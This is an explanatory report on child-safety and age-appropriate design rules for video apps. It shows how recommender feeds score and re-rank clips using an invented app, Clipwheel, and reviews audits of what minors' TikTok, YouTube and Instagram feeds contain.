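# Age-appropriate design and child safety rules for recommender systems and mobile apps

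## What does age-appropriate design mean, and which services does it cover?

Age-appropriate design means building an online service so that its data use, features and content suit the ages of the children who use it. Britain put the idea into a statutory code in 2020, and a growing number of laws elsewhere now govern how social media, video and games companies treat users under 18. "Child" and "minor" usually mean anyone under 18, though some laws set a lower age.

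Clipwheel is an invented app that shows short videos to people of all ages, and 150,000 of its two million monthly users in Britain are 14. When a 14-year-old girl finishes a clip about football boots, a recommender system picks a clip about goalkeeping to play next. A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting what the user will do with each. The company makes these predictions through profiling, which means using data about a person's behaviour or traits to predict their interests or conduct. If the girl lingers on diet videos three nights running, the company may profile her as someone who will watch more of them. A default setting is the state a feature is in until someone changes it, such as whether strangers can message a new account. On Clipwheel, age-appropriate design might mean that a 14-year-old's account starts out private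 and sends no notifications at night.

The design that suits a child changes quickly with age. Grace, Abel and Salen (2023), in *Child-Centered Design in the Digital World*, compared the British code with the version California enacted in 2022 and found the same five age bands in both: 0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17. The British code describes each band in detail, while the Californian law mostly lists them.

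### Four kinds of risk

Researchers and regulators sort the risks children face online into four types. The research network EU Kids Online devised the scheme in 2009 with three types (content, contact and conduct), and *The 4Cs* (Livingstone and Stoilova, 2021) set out the version now in use.

Content risk arises when a child meets potentially harmful material, as when Clipwheel's feed serves the girl a gory street fight. Contact risk arises when an adult starts a potentially harmful interaction with a child. Many recommender systems suggest people as well as videos, so a stranger can find her through a suggested account. Conduct risk usually involves other children. For example, classmates might mock her in the comments under her video, or she might join them in mocking someone else. The fourth type, contract risk, covers commercial and contractual arrangements that exploit the child, such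 as terms that let the company profile her for advertisers or a prize draw that works like gambling and takes her birthday money.

The 2009 scheme already included the fourth type, commercial risk, but as a row in a table whose columns were the three Cs. Most organisations that borrowed the scheme kept the columns and dropped the rows, so commercial risk was overlooked until researchers gave it its own C. Livingstone and Stoilova prefer to call it "contract" rather than "commercial" or "consumer" because the risk can also come from an agreement with a public body or a non-profit organisation. Schools in England use "commerce", as Govender explains in *The 4 Cs of online safety* for the child-protection charity NSPCC.

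Sources also differ in how they describe the child's role. Better Internet for Kids (2025), a European Commission programme, labels the child a recipient of content, a participant in contact, an actor in conduct and a consumer in contract. Livingstone and Stoilova had already moved away from such labels because "participant" can suggest that a child willingly takes part in abuse.

Their paper separates risk, the probability of harm, from harm itself. A child who sees pornography has run a risk, but whether damage follows depends on the child, the family and the design of the service. Counting violent videos in a feed therefore measures exposure, not harm. The paper also lists risks to privacy, health and fair treatment that cut across all four types. When they consulted 125 child-safety practitioners from more than 20 countries, several raised the health effects of excessive screen use. Compulsive-use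 features, which prolong or restart use, fit best among these cross-cutting risks, because endless scrolling and autoplay, for example, can have that effect even when the videos are harmless.

### The best interests of the child

A service could remove nearly all of these risks by shutting children out. The main legal reason not to is the "best interests of the child", a principle in Article 3 of the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which underlies much of this field. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) applies the treaty to digital life. A general comment is guidance to governments on how to carry out their existing duties under the treaty. The Committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries for this one.

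According to the Committee, governments should make the best interests of every child "a primary consideration" in the design, regulation and management of digital services. That requires a judgement about the specific context that considers all of the child's rights. The rights to information, expression, privacy and play can conflict with the right to protection from harm.

If Clipwheel blocked every search containing the word "suicide", the filter would keep the girl away from a helpline's videos as well as dangerous ones. The Committee says that companies and schools should use content controls only to stop harmful material, and that any limit on expression must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. If the company gave parents a log of everything their child watches, some would spot trouble early. But the Committee warns that monitoring tools can stop a child from seeking help, and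 that privacy may be vital where the parent is the threat. It wants monitoring to be proportionate and to loosen as the child matures, out of respect for the child's "evolving capacities". Checking every user's age could also affect privacy, since the Committee counts mandatory identity verification among the practices that may interfere with it. Children told the Committee that adults might not understand how much digital play matters to them, and the Committee says age ratings should not curtail children's access to the digital environment as a whole.

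The Committee leaves governments little discretion on a few matters. They should ban by law the profiling of children of any age for commercial purposes, and should ensure that recommender systems do not put paid content ahead of children's own choices. The ban clearly covers targeted advertising. The text does not make clear whether it also covers a personalised feed (a stream of items ordered by profiling the user) that carries no targeted ads but keeps a child watching on a service that depends on advertising revenue.

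The best-interests standard is also hard to apply in practice. Grace and colleagues point out that the British code defines best interests as whatever is best for the individual child, while a designer chooses one default for a very large number of children. For example, a night-time block on messages may help most 14-year-olds but cut off one who has nobody else to talk to.

### Three tests of coverage

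A law must specify which services it covers before its design requirements can bind a company. Legislators have relied on three tests to do this, and each gives a different result for Clipwheel.

The narrowest approach covers services directed to children. The main US federal law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), takes this approach and protects only children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against commercial websites and apps, including connected toys. To decide whether a service is directed to children, officials consider factors such as its subject matter, animated characters, child celebrities, advertising and evidence about its real audience. A service is not child-directed just because some children visit it, according to the National Law Review's summary of the FTC's guidance. A "mixed audience" service is directed to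 children but does not have them as its primary audience, according to the definition in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Such a service must ask users their age, or determine it by another reasonable means, before it collects personal information for anything beyond a few limited purposes. The FTC added this definition in its 2025 amendments to clarify a category that already existed.

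Clipwheel is probably not directed to children under COPPA, because it offers cookery, football and comedy for a general audience. Its 14-year-old users would not change that even if they made up half the audience, because COPPA defines a child as someone under 13. A cartoon channel with toy reviews for eight-year-olds could make the service directed to children.

COPPA also applies to a general-audience service if the company has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC has given examples of how advertising networks and plug-ins that operate on other companies' sites can acquire such knowledge. The site may tell the network that it caters to children, an employee of the network may recognise this from the content, or a worried parent may write in. If a mother tells Clipwheel that her son is 11 and has an account, the company very likely has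 actual knowledge about him. COPPA does not cover Clipwheel's 14-year-old users, even if the company knows their ages.

A legislature could, however, apply the actual-knowledge test to users under 18 instead of under 13. Clipwheel would then owe duties to the girl who entered her true date of birth at sign-up, but not to her friend who claimed to be 25, unless the company learned the friend's real age some other way. This creates a bad incentive, because a company that avoids asking about age takes on fewer duties than one that asks. Grace and colleagues report a related criticism of COPPA, that companies sidestep it by declaring that they do not target under-13s.

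Britain chose the widest test, applying its code to services "likely to be accessed by children", where "likely" means more probable than not and a child is anyone under 18. *Services covered by this code*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains that Parliament chose this test because child-protection regimes abroad had covered only services designed for children and so missed others that children were using. The code covers most apps, games, search engines, streaming services and news sites, including free ones funded by advertising. It excludes counselling and other preventive services, scheduled broadcasts, and websites that only describe an offline business.

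For a service not aimed at children, the test is whether a "significant number" of children use it. The ICO's *'Likely to be accessed' by children* sets a low threshold, counting any number that is more than insignificant. Terms of service that forbid under-18s make no difference if children use the service anyway. The ICO gives hypothetical examples instead of a fixed figure because, it says, services and their risks differ too much. A dating site with two million monthly users, more than 50,000 of them aged 15 to 17, has a significant number. A dating site for the over-50s, with 200,000 users and fewer than 20 under-age visitors a month, does not. The ICO warns that these figures are not benchmarks, but Clipwheel clearly meets the test. Its 14-year-olds alone make up 7.5% of its British users, while 15- to 17-year-olds make up about 2.5% of users in the first example.

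So Britain's code protects the girl, and the US federal rule, on the same facts, does not.

Companies can also try to avoid the wide test by claiming that they have no significant number of child users. In assessing the need for its guidance, the ICO wrote that such claims were putting the code's success at risk. The test also affects adults. A company within scope can either give every user the protections or use age assurance (any method of finding out a user's age or age band) to tell children from adults. The first choice changes the service for adults who never asked for it, and the second may require personal data from everyone. The ICO advises services unsuitable for children, such as the dating site, to keep children out, and a tick-box declaration of age is not enough. Clipwheel welcomes all ages, so it has to meet the code's standards.

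The three tests also reflect the order in which the rules arrived. Congress passed COPPA in 1998, and the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists its primary goal as giving parents control over the information companies collect from young children. The COPPA rule took effect in April 2000, and parental consent was the dominant approach for about twenty years. The British code, which took effect in September 2020 with a one-year grace period, shifted the responsibility from parents giving consent to companies designing their services appropriately. California passed its adaptation in 2022 and has had to defend it in court. Later laws targeted particular feeds and features, and the most recent set minimum ages for social media accounts. The 5Rights Foundation's *IEEE analysis suggests growing global trend toward age-appropriate design* lists advances in Brazil, Indonesia and Greece in 2025,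 and new Chinese measures on content that may harm minors, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The foundation campaigns for such rules, so its claim of a growing consensus is partly advocacy.

### IEEE 2089, a standard for design teams

Most of these laws specify what a service must achieve and leave the engineering to the company. IEEE 2089, a voluntary standard, provides a procedure, but following it does not amount to complying with any law. The engineers' professional association IEEE (2021) based the standard on principles that the 5Rights Foundation developed with young people, and still lists it as active.

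A team that adopts the standard first fills seven roles, including a champion in top management, an "age appropriate lead" and a child rights advocate, who speaks for children who cannot be present. One person may hold several roles, and the team need not hire an outside expert. Next, the team consults a diverse range of children and parents and opens an "age appropriate register", a running record of every hazard and opportunity the product creates for children. At Clipwheel, one entry might list autoplay as a hazard because a 14-year-old watching alone at midnight could lose sleep. The entry also lists possible remedies, the one chosen, the results of trials with children, and the person responsible.

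The instructions require the team to turn off by default persuasive features that push engagement and features that lessen privacy. The team must also reduce all four types of risk and the automated recommendation of harmful material, protect children from features that extend use, particularly at night, and never profile them for targeted advertising. Where a child's rights conflict, the child's best interests are "paramount", a stronger term than the UN Committee's "a primary consideration". After launch, the team regularly checks whether the remedies still work. This matters most for products that use machine learning, because their behaviour can change without a redesign. A company can claim full conformance only if it completes every required task.

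IEEE 2089 is largely a process standard. The team sets its own criteria for how much risk is tolerable and decides with its stakeholders how often to reassess it, so two companies could both follow the standard and give the same 14-year-old noticeably different feeds.

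## How does a feed choose what a child sees, and how can that be changed?

Each time a user swipes, a large video app has to choose one clip from millions, usually in stages. The software gathers candidates, predicts how the user will respond to each, turns the predictions into a score, adjusts the ranking, and records what the user does next. Few companies publish the details, but X (2026), formerly Twitter, has released the code behind its main feed, which shows how each stage works. X carries more text than Clipwheel, so its numbers may not apply to other apps, and outsiders cannot confirm that the company runs exactly the code it published.

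### From a library of clips to one screen

X gathers candidates from two pools: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts by everyone else. To search the second pool, a model converts the user's history and every post into lists of numbers called embeddings, then retrieves the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. If the girl on Clipwheel has lingered on football and diet clips, a system like this will retrieve more of both. The software then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or containing muted words.

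Next, a second model estimates how likely the user is to take each of a number of actions. X's documentation from May 2026 names fifteen, including liking, replying, watching a video, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum of these predictions:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The company chooses the weights. Suppose Clipwheel uses only two, 1 for watching to the end and 2 for a like. For a comedy clip, the model predicts a 0.50 chance that the girl watches to the end and a 0.10 chance that she likes it, so the clip scores 0.50 + (2 × 0.10) = 0.70. For an extreme-diet clip, the chances are 0.70 and 0.04, so it scores 0.70 + (2 × 0.04) = 0.78. The diet clip plays next, although she is less than half as likely to like it and nobody at Clipwheel decided to promote extreme dieting.

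X added its actual weights to the public code in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link, 0.004 for each second of viewing and −234 for a report. The weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular user will act, so rare actions need large weights to affect the score. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report subtracts 0.234, about half of what a certain like would add. Other people's likes and reports do not enter the sum, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

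X then re-ranks the posts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts by accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. A further step balances score against variety, and a final round of checks removes spam, gore and other material that the rules forbid. Re-ranking matters for children because X's model scores each post independently of the others. If nine of the ten best-scoring clips are about dieting, the scoring stage cannot detect the pattern, and only re-ranking can break up the run.

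### How one view changes the next choice

The system adds the girl's response to the diet clip to her history, which shapes the next round of candidates and predictions. The response can also become training data for the model that serves all users.

Suppose a second diet clip had predictions of 0.60 for a full view and 0.04 for a like. Its score of 0.68 would have placed it below the comedy clip, at 0.70. After she watches the first diet clip to the end, the model raises the second clip's predicted chance of a full view to 0.68. Its score rises to 0.76, so the feed shows it instead of the comedy clip. She may have watched the first clip out of curiosity or alarm, but a full view looks the same in the data whatever the reason. Because the comedy clip isn't shown, the system collects no data on whether she would have enjoyed it. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's choices produce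 the behaviour it uses to make its next choices.

A feed can adapt to a user's interests quickly. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research in which TikTok began to amplify content matching a user's interests, often within 200 recommendations. The same paper reports that the median user watches about 90 videos a day. At that rate, 200 recommendations take a little over two days.

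Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested which signals drive the loop. They ran 30 automated TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". Their later viewing affected the feed far more than these searches did. Mental health videos grew to about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, whichever search they had started with. Accounts that skipped such videos still got 11% to 13%, which the researchers interpret as a lasting effect of the first day's searches. Even when skipping, every account stayed on a video for about seven seconds, so a real teenager who swipes away at once might see the topic fade faster.

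The similarity of the feeds after two opposite searches suggests a wider problem, which is that a recommender can match clips by subject without separating opposing messages about it. Embeddings place clips near each other when they share subjects, words and images, or when the same people watch them. *Tied In on TikTok* (2026) sorts eating-disorder videos into those that promote a disorder, those that describe living with one, and those about recovery. It classes "what I eat in a day" clips as promotion and clips of people eating during recovery as recovery, though both show a young person and a plate of food. A girl who watches a recovery clip for encouragement may receive calorie-counting clips next, because watching to the end shows her interest in the subject but not whether she wants to see support for recovery or promotion of a disorder.

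Software that labels clips directly has trouble with the same boundary. *A Novel Site-Agnostic Multimodal Deep Learning Model to Identify Pro-Eating Disorder Content* (2023) describes a classifier that reads images and text together. It labelled 128 of 447 posts (28.6%) from Reddit recovery forums as promoting eating disorders. The paper cites earlier research showing that recovery forums do contain such posts, but the count alone doesn't show how many of the 128 were labelled correctly.

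### Scrolling, autoplay, notifications and streaks

A feedback loop relies on a steady supply of data about the user's behaviour, and compulsive-use features provide it. Endless scrolling, for example, removes the bottom of the page, where a user would otherwise pause and decide whether to continue. If Clipwheel showed clips in pages of 20, a girl who watches 200 a day would reach the bottom of a page about ten times a day. With endless scrolling she never does, and each swipe adds another measurement of how long she stayed on a clip.

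Autoplay starts the next clip before she has chosen anything, which raises the number of full views but makes each one weaker evidence of interest. An eight-second clip can play to the end while she looks away to answer her brother, and Clipwheel's formula counts it as a full view.

Notifications can bring a user back after she has left the app. Clipwheel could predict how likely she is to open each possible notification, as it does for clips, and send the one she is most likely to open. If she responds at 11 p.m., Clipwheel has a record that notifications work at that hour. A streak counts consecutive days of use and returns to zero after a missed day. By day 60 she may open the app only to keep her streak, but the clips she scrolls through while there are added to her history like any others.

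In *Personalization and Youth Online*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hales and Hawkins (2026) link endless scrolling, notifications and feedback signals to prolonged use, repeated checking and difficulty in stopping. The forum is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and public officials. Hales and Hawkins use the word "addictive" cautiously, attributing it to "some researchers and policymakers". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *New EU Guidelines Set to Strengthen Digital Safety for Children in Europe* adds variable rewards to the list. On a video feed, for example, a child has to swipe to find out whether the next clip is wonderful or dull.

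Turning these features off also has drawbacks. Hales and Hawkins point out that autoplay suits long lessons, and that features which reduce tapping and clicking help people with some motor or cognitive disabilities. They suggest treating a feature differently when it serves education or accessibility. Without autoplay, Clipwheel would also collect fewer measurements, but each would be more informative, because a girl who taps a clip to start it has at least chosen it.

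### Removing harmful clips

The most direct remedy is a filter. A classifier estimates how likely each clip is to be harmful, and the company removes every clip that scores above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the girl watches 200 clips a day, 1% of the clips the system would pick are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of those. Over a week the system picks 1,400 clips, 14 of them harmful. On average, the filter stops 12.6 of these and lets 1.4 through. If all 150,000 of Clipwheel's 14-year-olds watched as much as she does, they would see about 210,000 harmful clips a week. Exposure also varies widely between children. If one girl's feed has drifted until 10% of the picks are harmful, the same filter lets through 14 a week.

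Clipwheel could catch more harmful clips by lowering the threshold, but the filter would also remove more harmless ones. If it removed 5% of harmless clips, she would lose about 69 of them a week, over five times the number of harmful clips it stopped. Recovery videos would probably be among the first removed, because they look so much like the harmful clips.

The misses follow a pattern. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) traces part of the problem to moderation tools that look for banned words and hashtags, an approach from a time when most posts were text. It adds that a clip, such as an exercise video, can worsen symptoms even if it wasn't intended to promote a disorder. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), an analysis of 4,492 short videos recommended to children, likewise classes some ordinary content as unsafe because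 of what it can trigger. (Two of its authors report paid work connected with lawsuits over social media.) A filter trained on obvious cases will miss clips like these. If the girl watches one, the system retrieves similar clips, which may well pass the filter for the same reason.

De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) tested strict filtering in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, using data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Their method uses past flags to set a threshold that keeps the expected share of unwanted clips below a chosen limit. It met the limits they set, but removing clips shortened the list and sharply lowered the quality of the ranking. With the limit at zero, the only option was to remove or replace every clip.

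Replacing the doubtful clips with ones the user had already watched and not flagged improved the rankings. This worked only if the user had also watched the replacement clip for some time on the first viewing, because users sometimes skip a clip the first time and flag it the second. However, Kuaishou's users were flagging clips they did not want, and a child may want a clip that harms her. If she watches diet clips to the end and never flags one, the method counts them as safe and can play them again in place of something else.

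A company can also apply different thresholds to different sources. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X skips 26 of its visibility checks when the user follows the author, on the reasoning that wrongly hiding a post does more harm when the user asked to see it. Under the same rule, Clipwheel would skip some checks for any account the girl follows, whether it promotes recovery or extreme dieting.

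### Changing the score

A company can keep a doubtful clip in the library but make it less likely to play. Clipwheel could subtract a harm penalty from each clip's score, equal to the classifier's harm estimate times a weight. If the diet clip has an estimated harm of 0.6 and the weight is 0.5, the penalty is 0.3, and the clip's score falls from 0.78 to 0.48. The comedy clip, still at 0.70, now plays first. A penalty suits uncertain cases better than removal because a recovery clip misjudged as harmful gets a lower score but remains available.

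Someone still has to decide how heavily to weigh a risk of harm against engagement. A fixed penalty also becomes less effective as the feedback loop raises predicted engagement, so it gives the least protection to the children who watch most. Suppose the girl keeps finding diet clips through search and friends, until the model predicts a 0.92 chance of a full view and a 0.05 chance of a like. The clip then scores 1.02 before the penalty and 0.72 after it, enough to rank above the comedy clip again.

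Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) model this drift in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*. In their model, recommendations can change a user's interests, including the tendency to consume harmful content. They find the point at which those interests settle and choose the recommendation policy with the best trade-off between clicks and harm there, rather than at the next click. In tests, their policies did better than the alternatives on clicks and harm together. The tests simulated film recommendations from partly real data, so they support the principle but provide little evidence of how a teenager's interest in dieting would develop.

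X's large negative weight for reports penalizes a harmful clip only if the user is likely to report it, and a girl absorbed in diet videos is unlikely to do so.

Capping repeats can limit harm that builds up over many clips, none of which would justify removal. If Clipwheel applied X's same-author discount to themes, a second diet clip would keep 62.5% of its score, falling from 0.78 to about 0.49. A hard cap might allow two clips about weight in any twenty. The cap would have to apply to themes, because a cap on authors does nothing when twenty people post similar videos. Clipwheel would also need reliable theme labels, and a cap on "food and weight" would also limit recovery clips. Users may not mind the variety. In a test on Bluesky around the 2024 US election, more varied feeds reduced contentious content and people still enjoyed them, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers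 found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

Clipwheel could also change the weights without using a harm classifier. If it cut the weight for a full view from 1 to 0.25, the comedy clip would score 0.325 and the diet clip 0.255, so the comedy clip would rank higher. The argument for this change is that watching a clip is poor evidence that someone wants to see it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared 715 X users' survey answers about their values with their feeds. X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with what angers them.

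A like is only a slight improvement, since it takes one tap and companies already count it as engagement. Better evidence comes from explicit feedback, such as topics the user picked, a "show me less" button or a survey answer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* found that the code Twitter released in 2023 gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending some time marking what they did not want.

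Few users give explicit feedback. De Toni and colleagues studied 7,601 Kuaishou users who had flagged at least one video in a month, which leaves out the roughly 71% of users who flagged none. Even in this group, 60% flagged fewer than one video in a thousand. Watching time followed the same pattern for flagged and unflagged videos, so a company cannot use it to infer the missing flags. About 8% of the users were later shown a video they had already flagged. Hales and Hawkins add that the effort of managing preferences may put young people off, and that choices made at sign-up go out of date as interests change. Explicit feedback therefore works better as a strong signal when a child gives it than as the only basis for a feed.

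### Ranking for long-term value

All these remedies adjust a system that still optimizes mainly for engagement. *Better Feeds*, a March 2025 Knight-Georgetown Institute report by researchers, technologists and policy specialists, proposes that platforms instead rank minors' feeds by default for long-term value, meaning outcomes that match what users want when they stop to think about it.

A survey question can bring this into the formula. Clipwheel would ask a sample of users whether a clip was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the prediction to the score. Suppose the prediction has a weight of 1, and the girl has a 0.60 chance of saying yes to the comedy clip and a 0.30 chance for the diet clip. The comedy clip then scores 1.30 and the diet clip 1.08. In *Long Term User Value* (2025), the institute suggests that a design may be failing its users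 if many of them regret the time they spent or report losing control over it.

Survey answers are harder to collect than watch time, which platforms record automatically with every clip. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, noisy answers and users' annoyance at frequent questions discourage platforms from using surveys. Pinterest uses surveys to evaluate new ranking models before launching them, but many companies ask only about general satisfaction and do not use the answers in ranking.

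Testing is harder still. If Clipwheel sends fewer notifications, use will probably dip in the first weeks, and a product team that judges the change by daily minutes will drop it. Any benefit, in higher satisfaction and fewer people leaving, may take months to appear. To detect it, a company needs a holdout, a comparison group of users who do not receive the change. *Better Feeds* asks for holdouts of at least twelve months, with independent audits and published results. According to the institute's later commentary, a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms run no holdout longer than a business quarter. The commentary links this to pay, because companies often tie promotions and bonuses to growth in engagement. Holdouts are especially difficult for small services, because one large enough to give a clear answer takes up a big share of their users.

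Defining long-term value by a user's considered preferences can also fail children. A girl in the early stages of an eating disorder might decide, after calm thought, that diet clips were well worth her time, and a feed using that measure would keep showing them to her. Long-term value can therefore replace watching time as the main aim, but harm still has to be judged separately. Where platforms don't know enough about what is good for minors, the institute says the default should be a non-personalised feed.

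### A feed without profiling

On Clipwheel, a non-personalised feed might show the newest clips from the accounts the girl follows. The feedback loop would stop, because what she watches would not affect what comes next, even if she watched ten diet clips to the end.

Such a feed can still be harmful. If she follows five extreme-diet accounts, she gets everything they post, with no ranking step to put a comedy clip in between. If she follows nobody, Clipwheel has to show her whatever is new or popular. Ordering by time also rewards people who post constantly. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* cites research suggesting that chronological feeds can encourage spam, increase exposure to harmful content and send users back to the ranked version. The institute considers the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones false, which is slightly at odds with its use of a non-personalised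 feed as the fallback for minors. The two positions are compatible if that feed is the safer choice only until a company can show that it has something better.

Hales and Hawkins also object that non-personalised feeds limit a platform's ability to protect children, because the protections depend on knowing something about the user. This is true of some protections, but Clipwheel could record that an account belongs to a 14-year-old, remove adult material, and order the remaining clips by time without keeping a record of what she watches. Their own report treats tailoring by age as separate from tailoring by observed behaviour.

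Their positive case for personalisation is stronger. A teenager who cannot ask a parent or teacher about health or identity may find accurate information because a system has matched it to her. One who writes science-fiction games in a rural area may find others who do the same, and one who is hard of hearing may get captioned videos without searching for them each time. These examples are only illustrations, but the TikTok test by Jamie and colleagues gives some evidence for the first. Accounts that searched for help and then lingered on mental health videos received more supportive videos than harmful ones, while accounts whose searches expressed distress and that then lingered received more harmful ones. The result is tentative because both groups kept receiving harmful videos and the software that labelled the videos was only moderately accurate.

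Personalisation can also make a filter more precise. A gym video may be one of the worst things in the library for a girl recovering from an eating disorder, though many of her classmates could watch it without harm. A filter that treats everyone alike must either show her the video or withhold it from them too. To treat them differently, Clipwheel would have to know or infer that she has been ill, which is among the most sensitive facts a company could hold about a 14-year-old. She could avoid the inference by muting the topic herself, if the control is easy to find and the company honours it. Otherwise, protecting her depends on limiting what the company may do with the information. Hales and Hawkins favour rules tied to the purpose of the processing over a general ban on collecting data. Under such a rule, Clipwheel could use what it knows about her illness to hold back diet clips, but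 not to predict which clip will keep her watching.

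## What do tests with child accounts find in the feeds?

Only the company can see everything that appears in a 14-year-old's feed. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to pay for an outside audit every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Checkbox* that the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok mostly used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. These methods can confirm that a company has a policy but reveal little about what a feed shows. Researchers therefore run test-account audits, in which they use accounts to pose as children and record what the service shows them.

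### How a test-account audit works

To audit Clipwheel, a researcher might open one account with a 14-year-old's date of birth and another with a 21-year-old's. A script runs both accounts from the same country at the same hours, watches diet clips to the end, skips everything else, and saves every clip that appears. People or software then use a written definition to label each clip as harmful or harmless. If harmful clips make up 12% of both feeds, the stated age seems to have made no difference.

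The labelling rule alone can change the result greatly. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, the analysis of 4,492 short videos, draws on an audit of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube from April and May 2023. The audit used 396 profiles posing as 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds, and 16-year-olds struggling with their mental health. Human coders marked a video "problematic" if it was unsuitable for children under 13, and "mentally distressing" if it might, for example, make viewers feel that something was wrong with them. On average, only about one in six of a video's coders applied either label.

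The researchers, however, counted a label as present if even one coder had applied it. By that rule, *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* classes about half of the 1,676 videos with usable captions as distressing and 39% as problematic. Of the 719 videos clearly made for children, 36% were classed as distressing, problematic or both. The distressing group includes a clip about hatching pythons and another about a $2,000 pizza. Requiring a majority of coders to agree would almost certainly have produced much lower figures. The audit had no adult profiles, so it cannot show whether children's feeds were safer than adults'.

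### Advertising in minors' feeds

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) compared minors' accounts with adults' accounts to test whether TikTok profiles minors for advertising. Each of the three pairs had one account aged 16 or 17 and another aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). For ten days in December 2025, every account spent an hour a day on TikTok's German feed, watching, liking and saving videos that matched its interest and skipping the rest. Software found advertising in 1,346 of the 7,095 videos. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the software about the type of ad roughly nine times in ten.

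The minors' accounts saw 28 ads that someone had paid TikTok to show, while the adults' accounts saw 515. The minors' ads did not consistently match their interests. The researchers take this as a sign that TikTok complies with the EU's ban on profiling minors for such ads, although 28 ads is a small sample.

Promotional posts by influencers and brands, most of them unlabelled, were far more common in the minors' feeds. Of the posts shown to the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 92% were about beauty, compared with 6% of those shown to the minors with other interests. The researchers call this 86-percentage-point difference the profiling effect. The effect was 60 points for the adult interested in beauty, and it was also larger for the minor in the other two pairs.

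These figures show that TikTok's personalised feed gives minors promotion that matches their interests, but not that TikTok targets promotion more closely than other videos. An unlabelled lipstick advert enters the feed as an ordinary video, and this account had been used to like and save beauty videos for ten days. If ordinary videos matched that interest just as often, the general recommender system would explain the result.

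### Does a child's stated age make the feed safer?

Three audits compared accounts set to age 13 with adult accounts, and their results conflict. Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, viewed 3,000 videos on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* used 20 accounts in Italy to collect over 7,000 videos in four days. Saffari and Pierri (2026) ran the largest and newest audit, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*. They used 36 accounts set to ages 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden to collect 36,971 videos, and labelled a sample of about 6,000. The table gives the share of videos labelled harmful when the accounts only scrolled.

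| Audit | Accounts aged 13 | Adult accounts | Labelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eltaher and colleagues, YouTube | 15% | 8.2% (age 18) | Researchers |
| *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Italy | 2.3% (median) | 3.4% (median, just over 18) | GPT-4o, from descriptions only |
| Saffari and Pierri, TikTok, Italy | 27.9% | 48.6% (age 19) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, from images and text |
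| Saffari and Pierri, TikTok, Sweden | 23.7% | 38.4% (age 19) | Same |
| Saffari and Pierri, TikTok, France | 24.5% | 22.5% (age 19) | Same |

The twelvefold increase in harmful content between the two Italian results for 13-year-olds on TikTok is more likely to come from the change of labelling method than from a change in TikTok, because software that reads only a video's description misses whatever the description leaves out. The Italian audit's finding of "minimal differences" between ages may also come from its labels. When people watched 100 of its videos, half of them from searches, they judged 26 of the 50 from adult accounts harmful, compared with 15 of the 50 from minors' accounts.

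The YouTube result, in which the child fared worse, also needs caution. Eltaher and colleagues describe one account for each combination of age and behaviour on YouTube and TikTok, so chance could explain part of the gap. YouTube also required a parent to supervise the child's account, and the researchers chose the least restrictive settings to imitate a child whose parents pay little attention. Their broad definition of harm covered misinformation and fraud, and its lowest severity level included a stand-up routine about political revolutions. On the other hand, a second person checked only the videos the first had called harmful, so the process could correct false alarms but not misses.

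Saffari and Pierri's software agreed only moderately with native speakers, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The largest category of harm everywhere was sexually suggestive content, much of which TikTok allows adults to see. In Sweden, material restricted to adults made up 8.6% of what 13-year-old accounts saw and 24.5% of what 40-year-old accounts saw, so TikTok's age limits seem to have some effect on this material. Content banned for everyone was no rarer in minors' feeds than in adults'. When the accounts only scrolled, its share was highest in the feeds of Swedish 13-year-old accounts, at 15.1%.

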